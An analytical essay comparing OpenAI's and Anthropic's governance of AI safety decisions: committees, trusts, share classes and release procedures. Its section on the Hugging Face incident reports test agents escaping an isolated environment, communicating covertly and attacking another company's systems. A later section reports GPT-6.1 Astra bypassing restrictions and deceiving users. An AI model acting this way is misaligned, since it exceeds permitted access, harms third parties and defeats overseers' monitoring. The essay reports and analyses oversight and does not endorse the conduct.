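OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware charity that operated in California, so the attorneys general of both states had a say in its restructuring. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that OpenAI first proposed to end all nonprofit oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California objected, and after a year of negotiation they allowed a different plan with conditions.

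Under that plan the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's original proposal.

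The mission-only rule appears in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October 2025. It requires the PBC's certificate of incorporation to include a clause that allows directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, benefits all of humanity.

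The same memorandum requires the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to remain a committee of the nonprofit. The SSC's chair cannot be a director of the PBC, but may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and receives everything the PBC's directors receive. OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the board, with Sam Altman as one of its members (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and the committee gained the power to delay a release, as Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reported.

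A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can also require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. A company writes its thresholds before it has seen the model, so a committee that could only enforce them could not act on a danger that nobody had anticipated.

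The arrangement's weak point is that the two boards consist almost entirely of the same people. If the Foundation considers dismissing the PBC's directors for neglecting the mission, most of the people voting will be deciding whether to dismiss themselves. At the time of the restructuring, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. The memorandum required a second such director within a year, and annual training for the others on their duties to each board. The second director is now in place, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards.

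### What a weight of zero leaves open

Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations lets directors decide how to weigh a small gain in safety against a large loss to shareholders. Under the rule, OpenAI's board cannot weigh the two when it makes safety decisions, because no loss to shareholders, however large, counts in itself.

If the words "or any other interest" are read literally, the board can't count financial interests or the wishes of employees, customers or founders for their own sake. These groups can still supply evidence. A researcher who warns that a model ignores instructions gives the directors a reason to think that releasing it would harm people, and that reason is just as good if no other researcher shares it. The board therefore doesn't need to add up stakeholders' preferences, but it must use what they know to judge what would benefit humanity.

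Directors who all obey the rule may still disagree about whether to release a model, since the mission does not require them to be as cautious as possible. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that the future will be safer if many people have access to powerful AI. A director who accepts this can favor an early release without considering shareholders' interests. Directors can also consider revenue as a means to the mission, because it pays for safety research and keeps OpenAI ahead of rivals that may be less careful. The rule allows such arguments, but an outsider cannot tell whether a director believes them or is using them to hide a concern for the share price.

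The Foundation's wealth creates a similar difficulty. At the restructuring it held 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion, and it has promised $25 billion for work on disease and on society's resilience to AI. It also holds a warrant for more shares if the PBC's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could tempt the committee to prefer speed. Directors might reasonably say that a richer Foundation would do more good, and so treat the value of its shares as part of the mission. The rule would then exclude every shareholder's profits except the Foundation's.

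Whether the directors may consider shareholders' losses also depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. Suppose that a six-week delay would cost OpenAI $1 billion but give its engineers time to halve the rate at which a model exceeds its instructions. If the directors treat the delay as a safety decision, they must consider only whether humanity would be better off with the model now or in six weeks. If they treat it as a decision about product quality, they must balance shareholders' interests against others' as usual, and could lawfully release the model now because the delay would cost too much.

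The published documents give only part of the definition. The rule covers everything the committee's members do in that role and the PBC board's decisions on the same matters. The committee's authority extends to safety and security practices in "model development and deployment", so it covers more than releases. The rest of the definition is in a resolution of the nonprofit's board from September 2024 and the contract that creates the approval right, neither of which OpenAI has published. The memorandum entitles California's attorney general to a copy of the contract.

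Budgets show how hard it is to draw the boundary. The share of computing power given to safety research affects safety, but so do the price OpenAI pays for chips, the number of products it launches and when it goes public. If the rule covered all of these, shareholders' interests would count for almost nothing anywhere in the company, which is not what investors agreed to. But if it covered only the decision whether to release a finished model, management could decide for financial reasons how thoroughly to test it. Not For Private Gain regrets that the rule does not expressly include lobbying, and has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

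The attorneys general supervise the nonprofit, so they can enforce the rule without being shareholders. They could act if the nonprofit's directors let a dangerous release proceed for commercial reasons. OpenAI must also tell California in advance of any material change to the committee's authority. Members of the public who object to a release still cannot enforce the rule themselves, but they can complain to an attorney general.

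### How a release decision reaches the committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how test results lead to a decision. OpenAI does not appear to have replaced this version, dated 15 April 2025, although it has since added other procedures. The framework covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

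Before a release, staff run automated tests on the model and send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG decides whether the model has reached a threshold, or asks experts to study it more closely. A model at the "High" threshold would significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. A model at the "Critical" threshold could create a new kind of danger, and needs safeguards even during development.

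When a model reaches a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that the protections work and the remaining risk. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stricter conditions, such as access for fewer users.

The Safety Advisory Group only advises. The chief executive or a designee ("OpenAI Leadership") decides whether to release the model and how much remaining risk to accept. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

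| Disagreement | Who settles it | What OpenAI has promised to record or disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Among members of the SAG | The SAG's chair | The reports, the SAG's decision and its reasoning, but not members' dissent |
| Between the SAG and management | The chief executive or a delegate, who may also decide without the SAG | A summary of the SAG's recommendation for employees who ask, and published reasons for major releases |
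| Between management and the SSC or board | The board, which can reverse the decision, or the SSC, which can halt the release | Nothing specific |
| Among members of the SSC | No published voting rule | Nothing specific |

Employees' right to ask for the SAG's recommendation is valuable because, if management went ahead with a release against the SAG's advice, an employee could find out and use the company's procedure for raising concerns. However, OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive details, and a summary need not reveal that some members of the SAG disagreed with its chair.

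Management appoints the SAG's chair and members to one-year terms and must approve any renewal. The people who prepare the case for the SSC therefore depend on the executive whose decision the SSC may have to overturn. OpenAI's previous board had this problem in 2023, when directors came to doubt what Altman had told them about a safety review. Kolter's right to attend the PBC's meetings helps, but most of what he hears there also comes from management.

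The framework does not specify whether a release needs the committee's consent. It gives the committee "visibility" and the option of a review, which suggests that a release goes ahead unless someone objects. The memorandum gives the committee an approval right, which suggests that OpenAI cannot release a model until the committee approves it. The difference would matter most when the committee was busy or badly informed, because its silence would block a release only if approval were required. The memorandum is the better guide to the committee's powers, because the framework predates the restructuring and still refers to a single OpenAI board. The chair's testimony suggests that in practice the committee reviews important models before release.

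Competition can also affect the decision for reasons other than profit. If a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the rival's conduct, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the rival's. The rationale is that OpenAI's caution prevents less harm once the same capability is available elsewhere. Shareholders would benefit from the lower requirements, but under the framework that benefit is not a reason to adopt them.

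OpenAI has since changed its safety process. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions reach the committee.

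### Two requested delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying, "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. He reported no resistance from the company.

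Requesting more data may be more useful to the committee than its veto. To veto a release, directors must conclude that the model is too dangerous, based on evidence that management assembled, and defend that conclusion against executives who know more. A director who asks for another test only has to show that the evidence is incomplete. The request still delays the release, and the committee learns something from the test. But such delays leave few public traces, so outsiders can't count them.

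Kolter's account leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the committee. The models, the reasons and the length of the delays are not public. His description would fit either a two-day wait for a missing test result or a two-month halt to a flagship product. The committee had been able to delay releases since September 2024, so one or both requests may have come before the mission-only rule took effect. The lack of resistance may mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays that management could easily accept.

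The committee could be effective even if it rarely used its veto. If executives expect it to reject a poorly tested model, they will test the model properly before they submit it, and the committee will have nothing to reject. To distinguish an effective committee from one that approves everything, one would need to see cases in which management wanted to go ahead and the committee did not.

### The Hugging Face incident

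The most serious known failure under the new arrangement happened during testing, not through a release. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of unreleased models in an environment that should have been isolated, but the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents, copies of the models working on separate tasks, had found a way to communicate, and around 700 took part in the attack. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

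Staff had seen warning signs for weeks. Agents had been exchanging messages since 12 May, and one team noticed the messages that month but did not understand them. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity with the evaluation, but advised that it did not need to be stopped. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The monitors that check models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior were not running on these evaluations.

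Each of these decisions concerned safety in model development, so on a plain reading of the memorandum it fell within the committee's remit. But engineers do not ask a board committee before restarting a test. The power to halt a release cannot prevent harm that occurs before release, and the committee could have stopped the tests only if someone had told it what was happening. It is not known whether anyone did. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation of the incident.

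The company's response moved some safety decisions closer to the engineers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring of all training and evaluations that give its more capable models access to tools. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, and it works faster than any committee of directors could. A board's role in such a system is to approve the rule beforehand and check later whether staff obeyed it.

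Bonta has since sued the Foundation as well as the PBC. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, broke its own policies, put growth ahead of safety and obstructed the state's investigation. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to invest significantly more in safeguards.

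If Bonta is right that OpenAI put growth first, people below the board made safety decisions for reasons the board is not allowed to consider. The mission-only rule binds directors, but an engineering manager with a launch date to meet has no such clause in their employment contract and probably never sees a question labelled "safety and security issue".

### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Weeks after the attack, OpenAI faced its first model at the Critical threshold. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model called Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed the finding in *Path to Astra*. In this situation, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework itself specifies none, because OpenAI had expected to update it before any model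 reached that threshold.

OpenAI strengthened its security during the training pauses that followed the Hugging Face attack, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. It also listed the protections it required for Astra. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising these safeguards when it should have drawn them from an existing standard. OpenAI could answer that it wrote the standard before resuming the riskiest work, as the rule requires. The objection is still a good one, because people who set a standard while an expensive training run is waiting have a reason to set one that the run can pass. OpenAI's August account of the pauses does not mention the SSC.

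OpenAI released the first version of Astra in September. On 28 September it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its task and for telling users what it had done. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reported that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

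Jain described the choice as a trade-off. OpenAI wants a model that keeps working when it meets an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models. But some obstacles are restrictions that the model has no permission to bypass, and Astra, being more persistent, was worse at respecting them.

According to Beaumont in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns. Jain, a member of management, announced the delay. Neither Jain's reported statements nor OpenAI's later account, which says only that "we" held the model back, attributes the decision to the committee. Most likely, staff raised the problem and management decided. The committee may have been consulted, or management may have acted because it expected the committee to object, but there is no public evidence of either. The case shows that OpenAI can delay a commercially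 important model, but not that the committee's veto caused the delay.

The delay also illustrates the uncertainty about scope. A model that exceeds its instructions may endanger the public, annoy customers or both. Jain treated the fault as a safety and alignment problem, which would bring it under the mission-only rule. Another executive could have called it a quality problem and asked what a delay would cost. OpenAI acknowledged in an essay of 30 November that its September pause in training had come at a real competitive cost, as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reported. The rule allows directors to know what a decision would cost, but not to let shareholders' losses decide it.

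### Part-time members and an undisclosed scope

Not For Private Gain published its main criticisms in September 2026. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the PBC, although it had hired people for its grants and general operations. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Without oversight staff, five directors would have to check the safety work of one of the world's largest AI developers alongside their other jobs, using summaries that the developer wrote.

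Under the memorandum, the PBC must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The Foundation could therefore demand a team of evaluators for the committee, and the PBC would have to supply it. Any lack of staff would be the choice of the Foundation's board, where nine of eleven directors are also responsible for the PBC's results.

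OpenAI has answered the criticism about independence more fully than the other criticisms. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board and to the committee, seven weeks before the deadline for having a second director who does not sit on the PBC's board. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and has advised the US government on testing AI models. He attends meetings of the PBC's board as a non-voting observer. The OpenAI Foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano also holds a government post, in which he will recuse himself from matters that concern OpenAI and from any evaluation of models.

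Christiano's expertise is probably more useful to the committee than his formal independence. A director who has trained such models can tell when a test was too easy and knows which data to ask for. If the other three members from 2024, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, remain, a majority of the committee will still have ties to the PBC, because all three would sit on both boards. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the restructuring published in October 2026, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It also noted that D'Angelo owns shares in Cerebras, a chip company with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract. The mission-only rule requires him to ignore such an interest but not to sell the shares.

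Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI has kept enough safety staff below the committee. The Financial Times reported in August that in July the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). This matters because the committee needs staff to write the reports it reviews.

In November OpenAI also agreed to give four outside organisations access to its models and internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR, for example, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Their findings could give the committee evidence that does not come from management, which it has lacked, but only if it can choose what they investigate and see their results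 before a release. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to inform the public and to meet its commitments to the White House, and has not described any such role for the committee.

OpenAI has not said publicly what "safety and security" covers. The natural place to do so is the report on progress toward the mission, which the memorandum requires the PBC to publish at least once a year. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use the report to disclose the contract's wording, each time the committee delayed a model or required safeguards, the committee's staff and budget, and what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack. The memorandum sets no date for the report, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the first one by early December 2026, more than 13 months after the restructuring.

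## Anthropic's trustees, founders, shareholders and staff: separate votes for separate groups

OpenAI's directors must leave shareholders' financial interests out of safety decisions, but Anthropic's must weigh them along with other interests. Anthropic instead protects its public purpose by limiting who can choose its directors. Its trustees, founders, investors, business partners and staff hold different kinds of shares, which carry votes on different matters.

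### The five share classes

An ordinary share gives its owner a vote and a claim on the company's profits. Anthropic separated the two before it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock, three of which carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Main holders | What the holders can decide | Claim on profits |
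|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and founders as individuals | 49.9% of the vote on general shareholder matters | Yes |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who fills a majority of the board's seats | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
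| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a body of up to five trustees without a financial stake in Anthropic. Its share lets it elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trustees can also remove those four. They have no vote on the other three directors, shareholder proposals or model releases.

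General shareholder matters include electing the other three directors. Protos pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that a majority of Founder LLC's members decides how to cast its whole 50.1% of the vote, so any four of the seven can decide these matters. The seven are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has no vote in the LLC.

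This rule counts founders equally, whatever their job or wealth, so the chief executive can be on the losing side. A 4–3 split among them has the same effect as unanimity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts each founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company. Four founders who together own less than 6% of Anthropic can therefore outvote all the other shareholders. They would keep this power even if they gave away nearly all their shares, and each has pledged to give away 80%.

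If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. This can't happen when all seven founders vote on a yes-or-no question, but after one founder left, the other six could split 3–3. The Class A shareholders would then decide the question alone, which they otherwise never do.

Outside investors have less than the full 49.9% of the vote. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder also has 1.6% of the total vote through personal holdings. The seven founders' personal holdings add up to 11.2%, which leaves 38.7% for other Class A shareholders, including staff.

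Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but their Class N shares have no vote on general matters. The shares gain that vote only when they are sold to an unaffiliated buyer and convert to Class A. Both companies can still press their views through their business with Anthropic. It has agreed to spend $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services and $111 billion on Google's, whether or not it uses them, according to figures quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others brought in about 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reported. A partner that wanted an earlier release could raise it while negotiating over scarce chips, and a shareholder vote would not prevent that pressure.

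The staff's Class E votes are the most unusual. thezvi writes that they depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity. The rule gives more influence to people who will not keep the profits from those shares, which should weaken the incentive to raise the share price, though donors may still want their donations to be as large as possible. The rule also favors employees who received a lot of stock. Someone who pledges half of their 1,000,000 shares gets 50 times as many votes as a colleague who pledges all of their 10,000, although the colleague gave up a larger fraction of their stock.

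### A delay that the trustees want

To see the effect of these votes, suppose Anthropic's management plans to release a model in two weeks, but the trustees think it needs three more months of testing.

The trustees can't order the delay, but they can explain their concern to management and the directors. The board can order the delay if at least four of the seven directors agree. The founders' 50.1% doesn't help management here, because shareholders don't vote on individual releases.

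Directors elected by the trust don't have to follow its wishes, because they owe their duties to the company and must use their own judgment. Four seats out of seven is also the smallest possible majority. If just one of the four joins the other three directors in siding with management, the release goes ahead by four votes to three. The trustees could remove that director and elect another, but two weeks is hardly enough time to find someone qualified who is willing to join in the middle of a quarrel. In a dispute over the company's general approach to testing, which might last a year, the threat of replacement would be far more serious.

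The trustees may also lack full control over every seat in the trust's majority. thezvi calls one of these seats "trickier" than the rest, and Anthropic says only that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect these directors. With a bare majority, a restriction on any one seat could leave the trustees one vote short.

If they succeed anyway and the board orders the delay, the board's majority could also dismiss the chief executive. But the founders run much of the company. Besides the two Amodeis, they include Kaplan, the chief science officer; Brown, the chief compute officer; McCandlish, the chief architect; and Olah, who leads research into how models work internally. If they threatened to leave and staff followed them, the directors would face the same choice as OpenAI's board in November 2023. The trustees have the better legal position, but they would need support inside the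 company to keep it.

### A shareholder proposal for faster release

Reuters reported in The Standard that the founders' votes extend to shareholder proposals generally. Suppose investors, tired of delays, propose that Anthropic release its models sooner. If the founders opposed the proposal and every other Class A shareholder supported it, it would get 38.7% of the vote and fail. If four founders supported it, it would pass even if every share outside the LLC were voted against it.

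Even if the proposal passes, the delay might stand. Most shareholder proposals at American companies are requests, and Delaware law leaves the management of a company to its board. The four directors elected by the trust could consider the result and still keep the delay. The founders could use the same 50.1% that decides the proposal to replace the other three directors, but those three would still be a minority on the board of seven.

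Directors could still learn from a defeated proposal what outside shareholders want, if they exclude the founders' votes. If a proposal received 30% support with the founders opposed, about 78% of the other votes would have been in favor, assuming that everyone voted. A board that looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that outside shareholders were content.

### An attempt to change or remove the trust

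In its 2023 account of the trust, Anthropic called it an experiment. The company wanted the trust to be hard to undo in a crisis but possible to correct. Most changes would need the consent of the trustees and of either the board or the other shareholders. As a "failsafe", a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power.

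Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, defend this exit in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They argue that something so new needs room for correction, and that shareholders need protection from trustees who misuse their position. The drawback is that the people the trust is supposed to restrain can also vote to weaken it.

The often-cited 85% supermajority comes from the company's charter before the listing. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a fact-checking page that rates its own evidence as partial, describes at least two routes. One has required 85% of shareholders' votes since November 2024, and another has involved 75% of the founders' voting stock. The 85% figure is a poor guide to what the trust's opponents would need today, because it was only ever part of the rule and the charter predates the Class E and Class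 F shares.

An 85% threshold could also require much less consensus than it seems to, now that one share carries half the votes. If the threshold applied to the listed company's general vote, investors could not reach it without the founders, since Founder LLC alone could block them. The founders would start with 61.3% and need another 23.7 points, or about three fifths of the remaining votes.

thezvi's reading of the S-1 points to a different test for the listed company, in which the founders together with the employees can overrule the trust. If that is right, the staff's "limited matters" include the most important question in the whole arrangement. Public investors couldn't get rid of the trustees without the founders. The founders, for their part, would need to win over employees, or at least those who had pledged the most shares.

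This gives staff a formal role that OpenAI's employees lacked in 2023. Unlike their open letter, a Class E vote would put one specific question to people with a recognised right to answer it. But the result might not be more cautious. If Anthropic's employees backed their chief executive as OpenAI's did, they could use the vote to defeat the trustees lawfully. The trustees are least likely to be defeated when staff share their worries, as some of Jacob Coxon's colleagues did when he resigned in September 2026.

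The founders' power can also end. International Business Times reported that if fewer than three of them remain in the LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear. The Class T share has no expiry date, and thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Directors would serve staggered three-year terms, so only about a third would be up for election each year. The Standard notes that companies once favored such boards as a defence against hostile takeovers. They slow down ordinary shareholders who want a change of course as much as they do a hostile buyer.

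### What the trustees are told and asked

Trustees who can replace directors need information to judge when to do so. Anthropic's charter entitles the trust to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. Morley and colleagues describe a separate agreement that lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose. Anthropic can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or when the effort would clearly exceed the benefit.

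That is a broad right, but it works only if the trustees know what to ask for. They could receive notice of a merger and still not know that a model had behaved strangely in testing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy fills part of this gap. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safe enough to release. Before they went ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the trust, but they did not need the trustees' approval.

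The same version gave the trustees a little more influence over the policy itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the trust. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, most extensively in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. The approval steps may also have changed.

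| Question | Who decided under the October 2024 policy | What the trustees could do |
|---|---|---|
| Is this model safe enough to release? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | See the decision and the evidence before release |
| Should the policy change? | The board | Give their view before the board approved the change |

Consultation elicits the trustees' view, but no rule sets how much weight the board must give it. The board could consult them briefly and then ignore their answer, though the directors would know that a majority of them owe their seats to the trustees.

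The release of Mythos in 2026 is the clearest reported case of trustees giving their opinion on a particular model. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April, Anthropic restricted it to selected organisations, which could use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploited them. The trustees reportedly encouraged the company to limit the release.

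If the report is accurate, the trustees took an interest in a specific safety trade-off, although Anthropic had predicted in 2023 that they would focus mainly on long-range issues. The report is much weaker evidence that they changed the outcome. Management had its own reasons to restrict a model that could help criminals break into computer systems, and may already have planned to do so. Neither side has published what management wanted before it heard from the trustees, which we would need to know to measure their influence.

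### Who holds the seats

On 26 October 2026 the trust had four members and one empty seat, according to Lichtenberg. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October.

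Only Shah remains of the original five trustees. Another of the five, Paul Christiano, is now a member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) but was no longer listed as one in October.

Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms, and those in office elect their successors, but they must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments. Morley and colleagues present this as a balance between independence and a close working relationship. The company needs trustees who understand it, but a chief executive who comments every year on who should oversee his company has some influence over how strict they are, even without a veto.

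thezvi thinks the trust still looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. The membership bears this out, since none of the four made a career in alignment research. For choosing directors, the experience of a central banker or the head of a large charity may be more useful than knowledge of how to train a model. It is less useful for judging whether management's evidence about a model is sound. The trustees could use their right to the company's resources to get expert advice, which would matter more than whether one of the five seats went to a specialist.

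The board has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard, its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's industry has long experience deciding when a product is safe enough to sell. The committee has only two members, so there is no majority when they disagree. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, but reports on the filing don't mention a similar power for this committee. It appears to examine risk before the full board decides.

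Unlike the trustees, the directors can own shares. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, holds 9,410, worth about $1 million at the end of November. A charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more in the listing, Financial Express reported. Hastings couldn't take that money back for himself. Still, the trust protects only the trustees from financial interest, and the directors they elect may lose money when they vote for a delay.

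Management also has unusual influence over who is nominated for the other three seats. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of the board, and this status exempts it from some rules on independence. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors, so she can help choose the people who supervise her.

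### Is the trust powerless?

Critics have argued since 2024 that the trust may be powerless. They said that its members could not stop a release, that shareholders could override them, and that it was hard to tell from public documents how large a vote an override required. They also said the trustees had been slow to use their powers. Jason Matheny left the trust in December 2023 and Christiano four months later, and both seats stayed empty for some time.

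Anthropic's own assurances supported part of this criticism. During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, investors and clients asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he said it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. A spokesperson told TheWrap (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*) that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even once it had elected a majority of the board.

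The explanation was correct but incomplete, because the trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, but can elect directors who can. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that a repeat of OpenAI's crisis was possible. Investors and the public want opposite assurances about whether the trustees can get a chief executive removed. A trust without that power would reassure investors but be of little use against a chief executive who put speed first.

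Events since then have answered some of the criticism. In December 2023 the trust elected one of five directors. It has since filled several seats, including those of Hastings and Narasimhan, and the listed company's charter lets it elect four of seven directors. Choosing most of a trillion-dollar company's directors gives the trust legal power. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* similarly describes the trust's influence as substantial but exercised only through the board's composition.

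The trust has used this power slowly. Jay Kreps, a director it had elected in 2024, left in May 2026, leaving the board with three members from the trust and three from the shareholders. Under the usual rule that a tied motion fails, the trust's directors could not have passed a delay that the other three opposed. One of the trustees' own seats was vacant again in October. There is no publicly known case of the trust removing a director or openly opposing management.

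As with OpenAI's committee, the lack of open conflict could mean that the trustees are effective or that they approve whatever management proposes. Their views on the February 2026 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy might have helped show which, because the company gave up a safety commitment and the trust had a claim to be consulted. But Anthropic has not published those views.

Experience elsewhere gives some reason for doubt. Fortune (2026), discussing the paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, counts three companies that have given guardians of a mission the power to override investors: Anthropic, OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Ben & Jerry's accused its parent company, Unilever, of dismissing the Ben & Jerry's chief executive for supporting the brand's political activism. Authority over a mission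 is worth little if someone else hires and fires the chief executive who carries it out. Anthropic's trustees are better placed, because they elect most of the board, which appoints the chief executive.

Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told Boston 25 News in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that, on the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models, and not to bend to business pressure. Eleven days later he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model. The delay was costly, but a founder announced it and no founder is known to have opposed it. It is evidence of what the founders want, and the trust's strength will matter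 most if they come to want something else.

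## Shareholder votes on AI risk at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

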